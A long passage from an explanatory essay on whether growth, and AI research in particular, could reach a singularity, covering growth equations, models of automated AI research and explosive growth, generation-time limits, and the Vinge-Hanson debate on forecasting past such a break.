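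Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern across other industries, products and firms. They attribute exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset the falling productivity of research, so growth can continue even as ideas get harder to find, as long as effort rises fast enough. Some of the past increase in effort came from sources that will run out, such as sending a larger share of people to university or into research. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes an estimate that temporary factors account for 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly US growth since the 1950s. Still, other sources of researchers remain untapped, including talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do research.

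Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens if the number of people falls. This is a serious possibility, because a stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and the figures he used were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy. A simple version of his model is

growth rate of knowledge = kN / A^β

N is the number of people, A is the stock of knowledge, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If ideas never become harder to find (β = 0), a constant population produces exponential growth. If the population instead shrinks by 1% a year, so does the growth rate. Growth of 1% this year becomes 0.99% next year and 0.98% the year after. All the future rates add up to about 100%, so with compounding, knowledge and income level off at about 2.7 (e) times their present values.

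With β = 3, an estimate based on the work of Bloom and colleagues, each doubling of the stock of knowledge means the same number of people can achieve only an eighth of the previous growth rate. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, income levels off only about 60% above today's, or 90% in a slightly different version of the model. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

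Income would still grow with a constant population, because people would still have some new ideas, but growth would slow. With β = 3, income that starts out growing at 1% a year would take 233 years to double, instead of the 70 it would take at a steady 1%. Jones accepts that population decline may not last, since groups with high birth rates could become a larger share of humanity. His result also doesn't rule out a singularity before 2100, because the United Nations expects little decline by then. But it reverses Kremer's argument, because the theory that explains the past acceleration predicts a slowdown once population stops growing.

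### How resistance makes an S-curve

Population and research both show growth meeting resistance. The correction described earlier, which turns exponential growth into a logistic curve, amounts to multiplying the growth equation by (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. Applied to a hyperbola with r = 2, it gives

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

The table compares the two, starting from 1 with a ceiling of 10 and k = 0.03. Without the ceiling, the hyperbola would reach infinity in year 33.

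| Value reached | Year, exponential with ceiling | Yearly growth then | Year, hyperbola with ceiling | Yearly growth then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.7% | 0 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 27 | 2.4% | 19 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 73 | 1.5% | 34 | 7.5% |
| 9 | 146 | 0.3% | 44 | 2.7% |
| 9.9 | 226 | 0.03% | 53 | 0.3% |

The percentage growth rate falls from the start on the logistic curve, but on the hyperbola with a ceiling it rises until A is halfway to the ceiling and then falls. World population followed the second pattern. Its growth rate rose over thousands of years, peaked and then declined.

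But this simple equation gives the wrong ceiling. Growth peaked when there were about 3.2 billion people, which would put the ceiling at twice that, 6.4 billion, and the population passed it in the early 2000s. A peak in the growth rate shows that something is resisting growth, but locating the ceiling requires knowing how that resistance increases. Anyone predicting where AI or the world economy will level off faces the same problem.

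The limit on growth can also change. *Modes of growth in dynamic systems* (Garrett, 2012) derives several kinds of growth from the flow of material and energy through a system. Growth can follow a logistic curve, but it can also be super-exponential if the available resources are expanding very rapidly.

### Whether new curves can keep replacing old ones

People who expect acceleration to resume can accept that every individual technology levels off. Kurzweil argued that a new kind of computer had always taken over when an old one reached its limits. Roodman makes a similar point about the world economy in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*. He writes that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. He thinks the present slowdown could be different, but that nobody can be sure. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the slowdown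 since the 1960s as permanent, but it is weaker as a forecast, because recovery from earlier slowdowns sometimes took many centuries.

New technologies might keep arriving because inventors build them by combining older ones, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) tests this idea in mathematical models where technologies age. When old inventions stay available for new combinations, the number of inventions in these models can reach infinity in finite time, but only under some conditions.

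The model of city growth mentioned earlier, by the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their co-workers, shows how quickly the replacements would have to come. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compared cities of different sizes, mainly in the United States, Europe and China, and found that many quantities vary as a power of population. The exponent for petrol stations is 0.77, so a city with twice as many people has only 71% more of them. For new patents it is 1.27, so the larger city produces about 2.4 times as many, or 21% more per person. Wages and crime per person also rise with city size, as does walking speed.

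They then assumed that a city spends its resources partly on maintaining its present inhabitants and partly on adding new ones. With N for population and b for the exponent of resources, this gives

dN/dt = cN^b − mN

where c reflects the resources available for growth and m the cost of maintenance. If b is below 1, maintenance eventually uses everything and the city levels off in an S-curve. If b = 1, growth is exponential. If b is above 1 and the city starts out large enough, its population heads for infinity, and the city stagnates or collapses when resources run out.

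A major innovation can start a new cycle by changing c and m. Each cycle must be shorter than the last because the time before a crisis is proportional to 1/N^(b−1), and the city is larger every time. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated that a cycle lasts a few decades in a large city. They saw successively shorter periods of super-exponential growth in New York's population, with brief slowdowns between them.

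The required acceleration is mild. If b is 1.2, a city ten times as large has a cycle only 37% shorter. With the exponent of 1.09 that fits New York, the cycle is 19% shorter. Suppose b is 1.2, the first cycle lasts 50 years and the population doubles in every cycle. The first four cycles then last 50, 44, 38 and 33 years, and infinitely many cycles would fit into about 390 years. So innovation postpones the city's singularity, but the schedule of innovations has a singularity of its own. A city that started with a million people would exceed 8 billion, roughly the world's current population, after 13 doublings, which would take about 320 years.

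The equation also may not describe how a single city grows over time. Its exponents come from comparing different cities, and one city may not gain the same advantages as it grows. New York had 7.9 million inhabitants in 1950 and 8.8 million in 2020, which is neither super-exponential growth nor collapse.

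## The case that AI research could feed on itself

Kremer's feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if better technology led to more machine researchers instead of more people. The argument is that progress will speed itself up once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so it doesn't depend on extending a historical curve. A century and a half of steady growth is weak evidence against this, and the earlier acceleration is weak evidence for it, because people did the research in both periods. The outcome depends on how strong the new loop is and how long each pass around it takes.

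### Solomonoff's and Moravec's loops

Ray Solomonoff, an American computer scientist, published a mathematical model of the loop in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, computing speeds double every two years, and then AI takes over the research that keeps them doubling. Each doubling makes the digital researchers work twice as fast, so they finish the next one in half the time. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 4 years.

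Solomonoff's full model also includes money. Let N be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending R a year on AI adds machines at the rate

dN/dt = Rx

and x grows at a percentage rate proportional to N. Sandberg works out the dates when x would double every four years with people working alone. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, the singularity comes after about 4½ years. If it buys a tenth as much, the wait is 11 years, and if it buys a hundredth as much, 21½ years. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long.

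This model measures time from the point when machines can do the work of human researchers, but it doesn't give a date for that point. Solomonoff expected machine intelligence to eventually become cheaper than human intelligence. Training the first machine would be expensive, but its owners could then copy it.

Moravec modelled people and machines both adding to the world's knowledge. He assumed that computing power rises exponentially with that knowledge, so if people alone added knowledge at a constant rate, computing power would double at regular intervals, as in Moore's law. Machines add further knowledge in proportion to their computing power. The table shows the model approaching its singularity, with the time left given in units of the doubling time that people would achieve alone.

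| Doubling times left | Machines' contribution (people's = 1) | Same, if doublings had stayed steady |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.93 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

In Moravec's model, with a two-year doubling time, computing power would be only 3% above its old trend ten years before the singularity, and machines would not contribute as much as people until two years before it. If the model were right, we could learn almost nothing from a long record of steady doublings about whether a singularity was coming.

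Both models assume that each doubling needs the same amount of research as the last. But sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers, so a realistic model has to include the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### The equation for automated research

The usual starting point is a fuller version of Jones's model from the previous section, which he published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

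Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, δ is the productivity of each researcher, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new exponent, λ, is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 52% faster.

To apply this equation to AI, recent models let A stand for efficiency, meaning how much research labour an AI system can supply with a given amount of computing power. If AI supplies all the labour and C is the computing power available for it, then L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

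dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation from earlier, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. A singularity requires an exponent above 1, so λ must be greater than β. This means the benefit of extra researchers must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

If λ = 0.6, the growth exponent is 1.2 when β = 0.4 and 0.8 when β = 0.8. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), provides a realistic starting speed. It estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled every year for a decade. The table assumes that efficiency is still growing at that rate when AI takes over all the research, and that computing power stays fixed afterwards.

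| Years after AI takes over | Efficiency, β = 0.4 | Efficiency, β = 0.6 | Efficiency, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 217 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 81 | 23 |
| 4.55 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

After one year, the three cases differ by less than 30%, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. After four years, the first is more than a thousand times as large as the third.

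Some papers use the letter r for λ/β, the returns to research, instead of for the growth exponent. The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They are 1.5 in the first column of results and 0.75 in the last, where the growth exponents are 1.2 and 0.8. Both measures cross 1 when λ = β, so either one can be used to tell whether there is a singularity. But the earlier formula for t* needs the growth exponent, and using 1.5 in place of 1.2 would put the singularity after 1.8 years instead of 4.55.

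Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual way to estimate the returns from past progress, which is to check whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. If it has, the returns are high enough for an explosion. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an input. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that is the input, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency implies returns of about 0.8, and the feedback loop dies out. But they also cite a newer estimate of sixfold gains, which implies returns of about 1.3, enough for a singularity. Counting only people as inputs gives higher returns, because the number of researchers could not quadruple every year for a decade. These estimates are too uncertain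 to show whether the returns are above or below 1.

The previous section's estimate for the whole economy, β = 3, would rule out such an explosion. Even with λ = 1, the growth exponent would be −1, and efficiency would grow only as the square root of time. A fast loop therefore requires AI software to be much easier to improve than technology in general. The rapid gains of the past decade suggest that it is, but the inputs were also growing fast during that period.

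Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of available labour, rather than of intelligence. A billion copies of a mediocre researcher might never produce what one brilliant researcher could. He still treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

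### From AI research to the whole economy

Economists have also asked what happens when AI does other work as well. The most detailed forecast is Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, mentioned earlier. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human job for less than a person costs. An economy could use its output to build such robots, so more output would again lead to more labour and more ideas.

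A simple model shows why this loop is stronger than the one in software. Suppose M machine workers produce output A·M, where A is the level of technology, and the economy spends a fixed share of that output on building more machines. M then grows at a percentage rate proportional to A. If A stayed constant, M would grow exponentially. But some of the machines do research, which raises A and therefore the growth rate of M.

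This happens even with λ = 1 and β = 3, the values that stopped the software loop. If the number of machines initially grows at 10% a year and technology at 2.5%, output grows at 12.5%. Output growth passes 30% a year, the report's threshold for explosive growth, after about 23 years, and output becomes infinite in the equations after 40. Ideas become harder to find throughout, but the number of researchers rises fast enough to make up for it. The loop would be weaker if output also depended on land or other inputs that nobody can produce more of. In this model, growth stops accelerating once the exponent on these fixed inputs passes one third.

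The robots in this example replace people completely, but explosive growth may require less than that. In many of the models Open Philanthropy reviewed, the crucial condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1. Roughly, this means that some amount of equipment, perhaps a very large amount, could replace any worker. At present, giving people more laptops eventually adds nothing to output, because nobody is free to use them. AI could remove that limit by operating the extra laptops itself.

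Davidson thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become capable enough in time, and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Together these imply a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100, though elsewhere in the report he puts it at about 30%. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow as population growth slowed. These probabilities are his personal judgements rather than results of the equations.

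Other economists thought explosive growth far less likely. In the survey that Davidson relied on, every expert gave at least a 90% probability that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey hadn't asked about explosive growth or mentioned AI as a possible cause, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. The economist William Nordhaus provided stronger evidence by running seven tests for an approaching explosion on American economic data. Five gave evidence against one, and the other two showed the economy moving toward explosive growth so slowly that it would arrive around 2100. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt an explosion within two decades, but not later in the century.

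More recent work has looked at connections between fields of research. Faster software helps people design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI systems that do research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many connected sectors at once. The model has a technological loop, in which research in one sector raises research productivity in others, and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

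Suppose AI does all the research in two sectors, software and chips, and the amount of research it can do is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. The returns to research in the two sectors then add up. Software with returns of 0.75 fizzles on its own, as in the last column of the efficiency table. Adding chip research with returns of 0.4 brings the total to 1.15, which produces a singularity that neither sector could produce alone.

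Davidson and colleagues fitted what they describe as a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it does not forecast a singularity within six years of today. It does show that automation can have explosive effects even if software research is not explosive on its own.

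### Tasks, experiments and diminishing returns

The most direct objection is that nobody has shown that self-improvement would keep accelerating. The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the assumption that it would in 2024, and Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect frictions to turn such growth into an S-shaped curve well before any singularity, but say it is unknown when the frictions would begin to matter.

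That timing matters a lot. In the β = 0.4 case above, efficiency rises a hundredfold in about 2.7 years, compared with 4.2 years at a steady threefold a year. The acceleration would save only a year and a half if the easy improvements ran out at that point, but more than eight years if they lasted until a millionfold gain. Thorstad's objection is strong because the equation assumes λ and β are constant, and there is no evidence that they would stay constant over so large a range. The objection applies less to the claim that automation would speed up research for a few years.

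Another objection is that the tasks AI can't do would limit how much it speeds up work. If AI did 95% of the work on a project instantly and people did the other 5% at their old speed, the project would go 20 times as fast, and using smarter AI or more copies of it would not speed it up further. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models a whole economy this way. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and a single essential task that remains unautomated can prevent explosive growth. Some tasks might stay with people because customers want a person to do them, as in care work.

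The bottleneck is much less of an obstacle if the set of automated tasks keeps growing. Suppose AI takes over half of the remaining human work every year. The highest possible speed is then 2 times the original after one year, 4 times after two and 8 times after three. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Firms would also have strong reasons to reorganize their work to avoid any task that held up the rest. So the objection holds only if some essential task remains difficult both to automate and to avoid, and it is hard to say in advance which task that would be.

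Computing power could limit this feedback, because AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. More efficient AI provides more researchers but no more computers for their experiments. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. If that computing power is fixed, the growth exponent becomes 1 + λ/2 − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and growth no longer leads to a singularity.

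A defender can reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that better researchers need fewer experiments. The supply of computing power is also growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold for the same money and spending on it grows 2.5-fold. But that growth comes from factories and investors, so the loop would depend on things that software can't speed up by itself. The share of research that depends on experiments is one of the most important unknowns in the argument.

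Some research also has to happen in sequence. A million copies can't finish a proof in a millionth of the time if each step depends on the one before. The exponent λ partly accounts for this, but a constant λ still means that every doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same percentage. If extra copies eventually stopped helping, the growth exponent would drop to 1 − β, which is below 1 for any positive β. Efficiency gains would then speed up research only if developers used them to run each copy faster.

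*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives physical limits on the speed of AI improvement from the power, cooling and data connections of computing facilities, and from the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. A low enough limit rules out a finite-time singularity. The paper also suggests that operators could prevent runaway growth by capping power or holding back new systems until they pass an evaluation.

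### The length of each pass

The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, so even the smallest improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But real feedback comes in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel back, and these are too short to notice. In AI development, one step can be the design and training of a new model, which takes months.

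Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. Suppose each generation adds A² to the capability A, starting from 1. The continuous equation with r = 2 and k = 1 would reach infinity after one year. If each generation takes a year, A instead goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. A grows double-exponentially but is finite on every date. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum, however small.

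Ord proves that growth in steps has a finite-time singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The capability A eventually passes every finite level if the generations continue without end.

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish by any given date, so A is still finite then. If A has a ceiling, it stays at or below that ceiling even after infinitely many generations. But if the times have a finite sum and A grows without bound, infinitely many generations finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

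Solomonoff's simplified loop meets both conditions, since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4. Moravec found a weaker requirement. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first and each generation designs the next, the time per generation falls as 1/n². If the first generation takes two years, a singularity follows after about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the time per generation falls as 1/n and the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

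The theorem implies that a literal singularity is much harder to reach, because no amount of improvement per generation can make up for generation times that stop shrinking. Ord estimates that these times vary widely: developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades and designing a better training process would take months, while an AI system could redesign the software tools around it in seconds. Such quick redesigns improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

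In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered AI systems that shorten the training of their successors. If each system trained sufficiently faster than the last, the shrinking time between generations could lead to a singularity. As Ord notes, they did not claim that such improvements could continue indefinitely.

As with the doubling times earlier, a loop without a singularity can still be far ahead of one with a singularity. Ord compares two loops whose first generation takes one unit of time, which we can take to be a year. In the first loop, generation times fall as 1/n and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, they fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. By the theorem, only the second loop has a singularity. If both start from A = 1, then after just over two years A has 620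 digits in the first loop and is 3.1 in the second. The second loop goes to infinity only after about a century.

A minimum generation time therefore doesn't prevent an upheaval, but its length matters a great deal. The next table assumes that each generation improves A by 50% and that generation times have already reached their minimum.

| Minimum generation time | Improvement in one year |
|---|---|
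| 6 months | 2.25-fold |
| 3 months | 5-fold |
| 1 month | 130-fold |
| 1 week | 1.4-billion-fold |

If the minimum generation time were six months, growth would be slower than the threefold yearly efficiency gains people have already achieved, but if it were one week, A would hit some other limit within months. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

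### What an explosion might look like

If each generation improves A by a constant percentage and generation times have a minimum, Ord expects growth to pass through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- In phase 0, people do the research and A grows exponentially.
- In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work and generation times fall towards machine speeds. The percentage growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
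- In phase 2, AI does all the research and generation times stop falling. A grows exponentially again, but at a much higher rate.
- In phase 3, A approaches a ceiling and levels off, and the curve turns out to be logistic.

A singular growth equation could fit phase 1 well, but the date at which it reaches infinity would be wrong, because the acceleration ends when generation times reach their minimum. The ceiling in phase 3 might come from the physics of computing, or much sooner from a shortage of training data or the limits of neural networks. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would end with a perfect reasoner. It might stop far below that and still surpass human ability.

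He also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. If automation made research just ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and a company three months behind its rival would be two and a half years behind by the old measure. Safety research and public deliberation about how to respond might not speed up as much. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would need to take over only nine-tenths of the work, provided it did that part almost instantly, because the remaining tenth would then take up nearly all the time.

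## The case that a near singularity makes forecasting useless

Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology could do. By the early 1990s, according to Vinge, more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to a near future they could not imagine. Even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans.

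Forecasters face the same wall. If a singularity is close, informed speculation about the near future may be useless, and that would include speculation about the singularity. Three separate arguments lead to this conclusion:

1. Forecasts extend known regularities. A break ends those regularities, so no forecast reaches past it.
2. Errors grow as the break approaches, so forecasts become worthless some time before it.
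3. The prediction undermines itself, because the forecaster trusts a trend up to the very point where, on the same forecast, the trend fails.

### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

A singularity would make all forecasting useless only if it ended every regularity that a forecaster could use. Vinge came close to claiming in 1993 that it would. He thought people could still recognize a mind that merely ran faster than theirs, but he expected a "strongly superhuman" mind to be profoundly different. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight even after living the equivalent of a thousand years.

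In 1998 Hanson, the economist who later proposed the growth modes, organized a written symposium to test the idea. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including Good, Moravec and Kelly. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge replied to them. A two-week open debate followed in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

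Vinge noticed that people he had talked to before mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human intelligence, while the commentators in the symposium mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had compared people facing such minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that any creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Goldfish cannot form general ideas about minds, so their failure to understand us is poor evidence about what we could understand.

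Hanson also thought the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept intelligent people from thinking seriously past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. The novelist Ramez Naam later made a similar complaint in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the writer George Dvorsky (Dvorsky and Naam). Naam said that people worried about climate change or poverty hear that the singularity will take care of it. Dvorsky defended the idea of a "social event horizon", a blind spot in our predictions, but was willing to retire the word "singularity" because it describes what we don't know instead of what we do.

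Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view like Hanson's had come to seem more and more plausible. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend a weaker one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He even described a superhuman that people could imagine. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would draw on a vast amount of unconscious processing.

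In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson wrote that he had expected a concept specific enough to discuss, but that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but Hanson thought he was unwilling to defend them.

Vinge's retreat to "less understandable" makes his claim more credible, but the claim no longer supports the view that forecasting is useless, because understandability is a matter of degree. Prediction also does not always require understanding. Someone who cannot predict any of a leading chess program's moves can still predict that it will win.

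On the email list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about how fast the change would be. Speed matters because people could keep revising their forecasts during a transition that took decades. Vinge expected progress to speed up sharply once machines could run simulations faster than brains. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of ever faster computing had barely changed the pace of progress. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might matter only after their total power passed some threshold. A sudden break therefore remains possible, but his reply does not show that the threshold exists.

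### What would still hold afterwards

Finney drew a different lesson from the comparison between people and lower animals. Insects do not understand people, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that predicts the parts of human behaviour that concern them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off people successfully. By the same reasoning, people might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything those minds think about.

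The laws of physics are the safest of these simple things. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, which they define as an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. It could not send a signal faster than light, and its computations would use energy. An experiment on a living organism would still take as long as the organism takes to respond, unless the AI could simulate the organism precisely enough.

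These limits are certain, but as Genewein and colleagues point out, it is hard to work out from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. Chess, for example, has far too many positions for any computer ever to search the whole game and play provably perfectly. A forecaster who knew only that might have expected machines to play badly, yet they play far better than people by using good approximations. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it. Physics therefore rules out some extreme stories about what would follow a singularity but leaves most of the interesting questions open.

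Predictions based on competition are less certain but more useful. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument that rivalry between states favours whatever technology makes a state more powerful, regardless of its effect on human welfare. Although Vinge described the singularity as a wall blocking our view of the future, in 1993 he used similar reasoning to predict what kind of minds would exist after it. He argued that laws against thinking machines would only ensure that someone else built them first, and that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour machines without such rules.

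Selection could extend such predictions to a world without people in charge. If many different agents compete and the successful ones copy themselves, agents that are good at gathering resources and spreading will become more common, whatever else they think about. In July 1998 Hanson offered one of his own papers as an example of using mathematics to predict behaviour after a singularity from first principles. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, called it well reasoned but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it.

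Clemmensen's objection is a good one. A single system that controlled everything would have no competitors, so we could not use selection to predict its behavior. We can still forecast what follows a singularity, but the forecasts have to be conditional. If many competing agents survive it, we should expect expansion, and if one agent dominates, we should expect whatever that agent wants. These forecasts are informative even if we cannot tell which case will occur.

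### Errors that grow as the date approaches

A forecaster who cares only about the years before a break has a different difficulty. Take a quantity that follows the hyperbola

A = C/(t* − t)

where C is a constant and t* − t is the time left. This is the case r = 2. Suppose we know C, but t* could fall five years before or after our central estimate.

| Years before the central date | Value if t* is 5 years later | Value if t* is 5 years earlier |
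|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11% lower | 14% higher |
| 20 | 20% lower | 33% higher |
| 10 | 33% lower | 2 times as high |
| 6 | 45% lower | 6 times as high |
| 5 | 50% lower | infinite |

The uncertainty about t* is five years in every row, but its effect grows as the date approaches because five years is an eighth of 40 and half of ten. The table overstates the problem somewhat, since a forecaster usually also knows the present value. If each possible curve must match a value measured 40 years before the central date, the forecast for ten years before that date ranges from 25% below the central forecast to 75% above it. The error still becomes infinite five years before the central date.

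Part of the difficulty disappears if we forecast a date instead of a value. On a hyperbola, we can usefully estimate when a quantity will be ten times as large even when we can't estimate how large it will be in 2070. The quantity reaches a given level M when t = t* − C/M, so an error of five years in t* shifts that date by five years, however high M is. With exponential growth, uncertainty about the growth rate makes the date less certain for higher levels. If growth might be 3% or 4% a year, the two dates for a tenfold increase are 19 years apart, and those for a hundredfold increase are 38 years apart.

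That answer is usable only if the world keeps following the curve. The five-year margin allows for an error in t* but not in the equation. The failed date of November 2026 also came with a margin of about five years. Any real process departs from the hyperbola before t*, so the infinite value in the last row could never occur.

The uncertainty may also shrink as new data come in. Suppose the error in t* is always a quarter of the time left, roughly the largest error that Von Foerster and colleagues claimed for past observers. With 40 years left, the date is uncertain by ten years, and a forecast for 20 years ahead could be 50% too high or too low. With ten years left, the date is uncertain by two and a half years, and a forecast for five years ahead could be off by the same percentages. In both cases the forecast covers half the time left before t*, during which the quantity on this curve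 doubles.

So forecasts get worse if people measure the future in years, but not necessarily if they measure it in doublings. Many plans take a fixed number of years. If a power station takes ten years to plan and build, its planners need a ten-year forecast, even when they can forecast only five years ahead reliably. This is the strongest version of the complaint about growing errors, because it does not depend on anything becoming infinite.

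It is also optimistic to assume that uncertainty about AI will shrink steadily. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between AI's growing contribution to research and the growing difficulty of that research. The outcome depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is hard to measure early and may change later. They warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, margins of uncertainty widen so fast that the mean or median forecast "may not be very informative for decision-making".

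For the hyperbola, both the mean and the median can mislead. Suppose t* is equally likely to fall anywhere within five years of the central date. Ten years before that date, the mean value of A is 10% above the median. Six years before it, the mean is 44% above the median. Five years before it, the mean is infinite, because t* might be arbitrarily close, while the median has only doubled over the preceding five years. A planner who relied on the median would overlook the danger, but could not use an infinite mean instead.

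Genewein and colleagues still recommend forecasting, using several models with stated uncertainty, tracking the main indicators and revising the forecasts often. They expect measuring and forecasting AI progress to become a substantial field of research. Their warning applies to forecasts that give a single number from the middle of a wide distribution, and a planner can avoid that problem by asking for the whole distribution.

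### Trusting a trend until it fails

A cook who sees the water in a pan warming by 10°C a minute can predict when it will boil, even though the temperature stops rising at that moment. Trusting the trend up to that point isn't contradictory, because the cook knows the boiling point from other evidence.

A singularity forecast can have the same structure. Vinge based his dates, 2005 to 2030, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He assumed that this trend would last until machines were powerful enough for superhuman intelligence. He expected our models of human affairs to fail at that point, not the hardware trend. The charge that he relied on the thing he expected to break therefore confuses the two.

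But his threshold was much less certain than a boiling point. At a workshop he described from August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most participants expected machines to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap takes 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes 50. Vinge accepted that if the larger gap was real, hardware might stop improving before anyone closed it. That is a serious weakness, but any forecast that extends a trend runs the risk that the trend will end early.

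The charge of self-defeat is much more damaging to a date taken from a fitted hyperbola. The forecaster has no separate evidence about when the break will come, because t*, the time at which the curve becomes infinite, is only a feature of the equation. The forecaster also usually agrees that the equation fails before t*, and so relies on it for a date outside the range where it holds. The curve can still support the conclusion that growth cannot continue on its present path, but it does not show what will end that growth, which may be a slowdown that begins decades before t*.

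### Forecasting the years before a break

Even if nothing after a singularity could be predicted, people who expect one in 2060 could still speculate about 2040. Most practical decisions concern these nearer dates.

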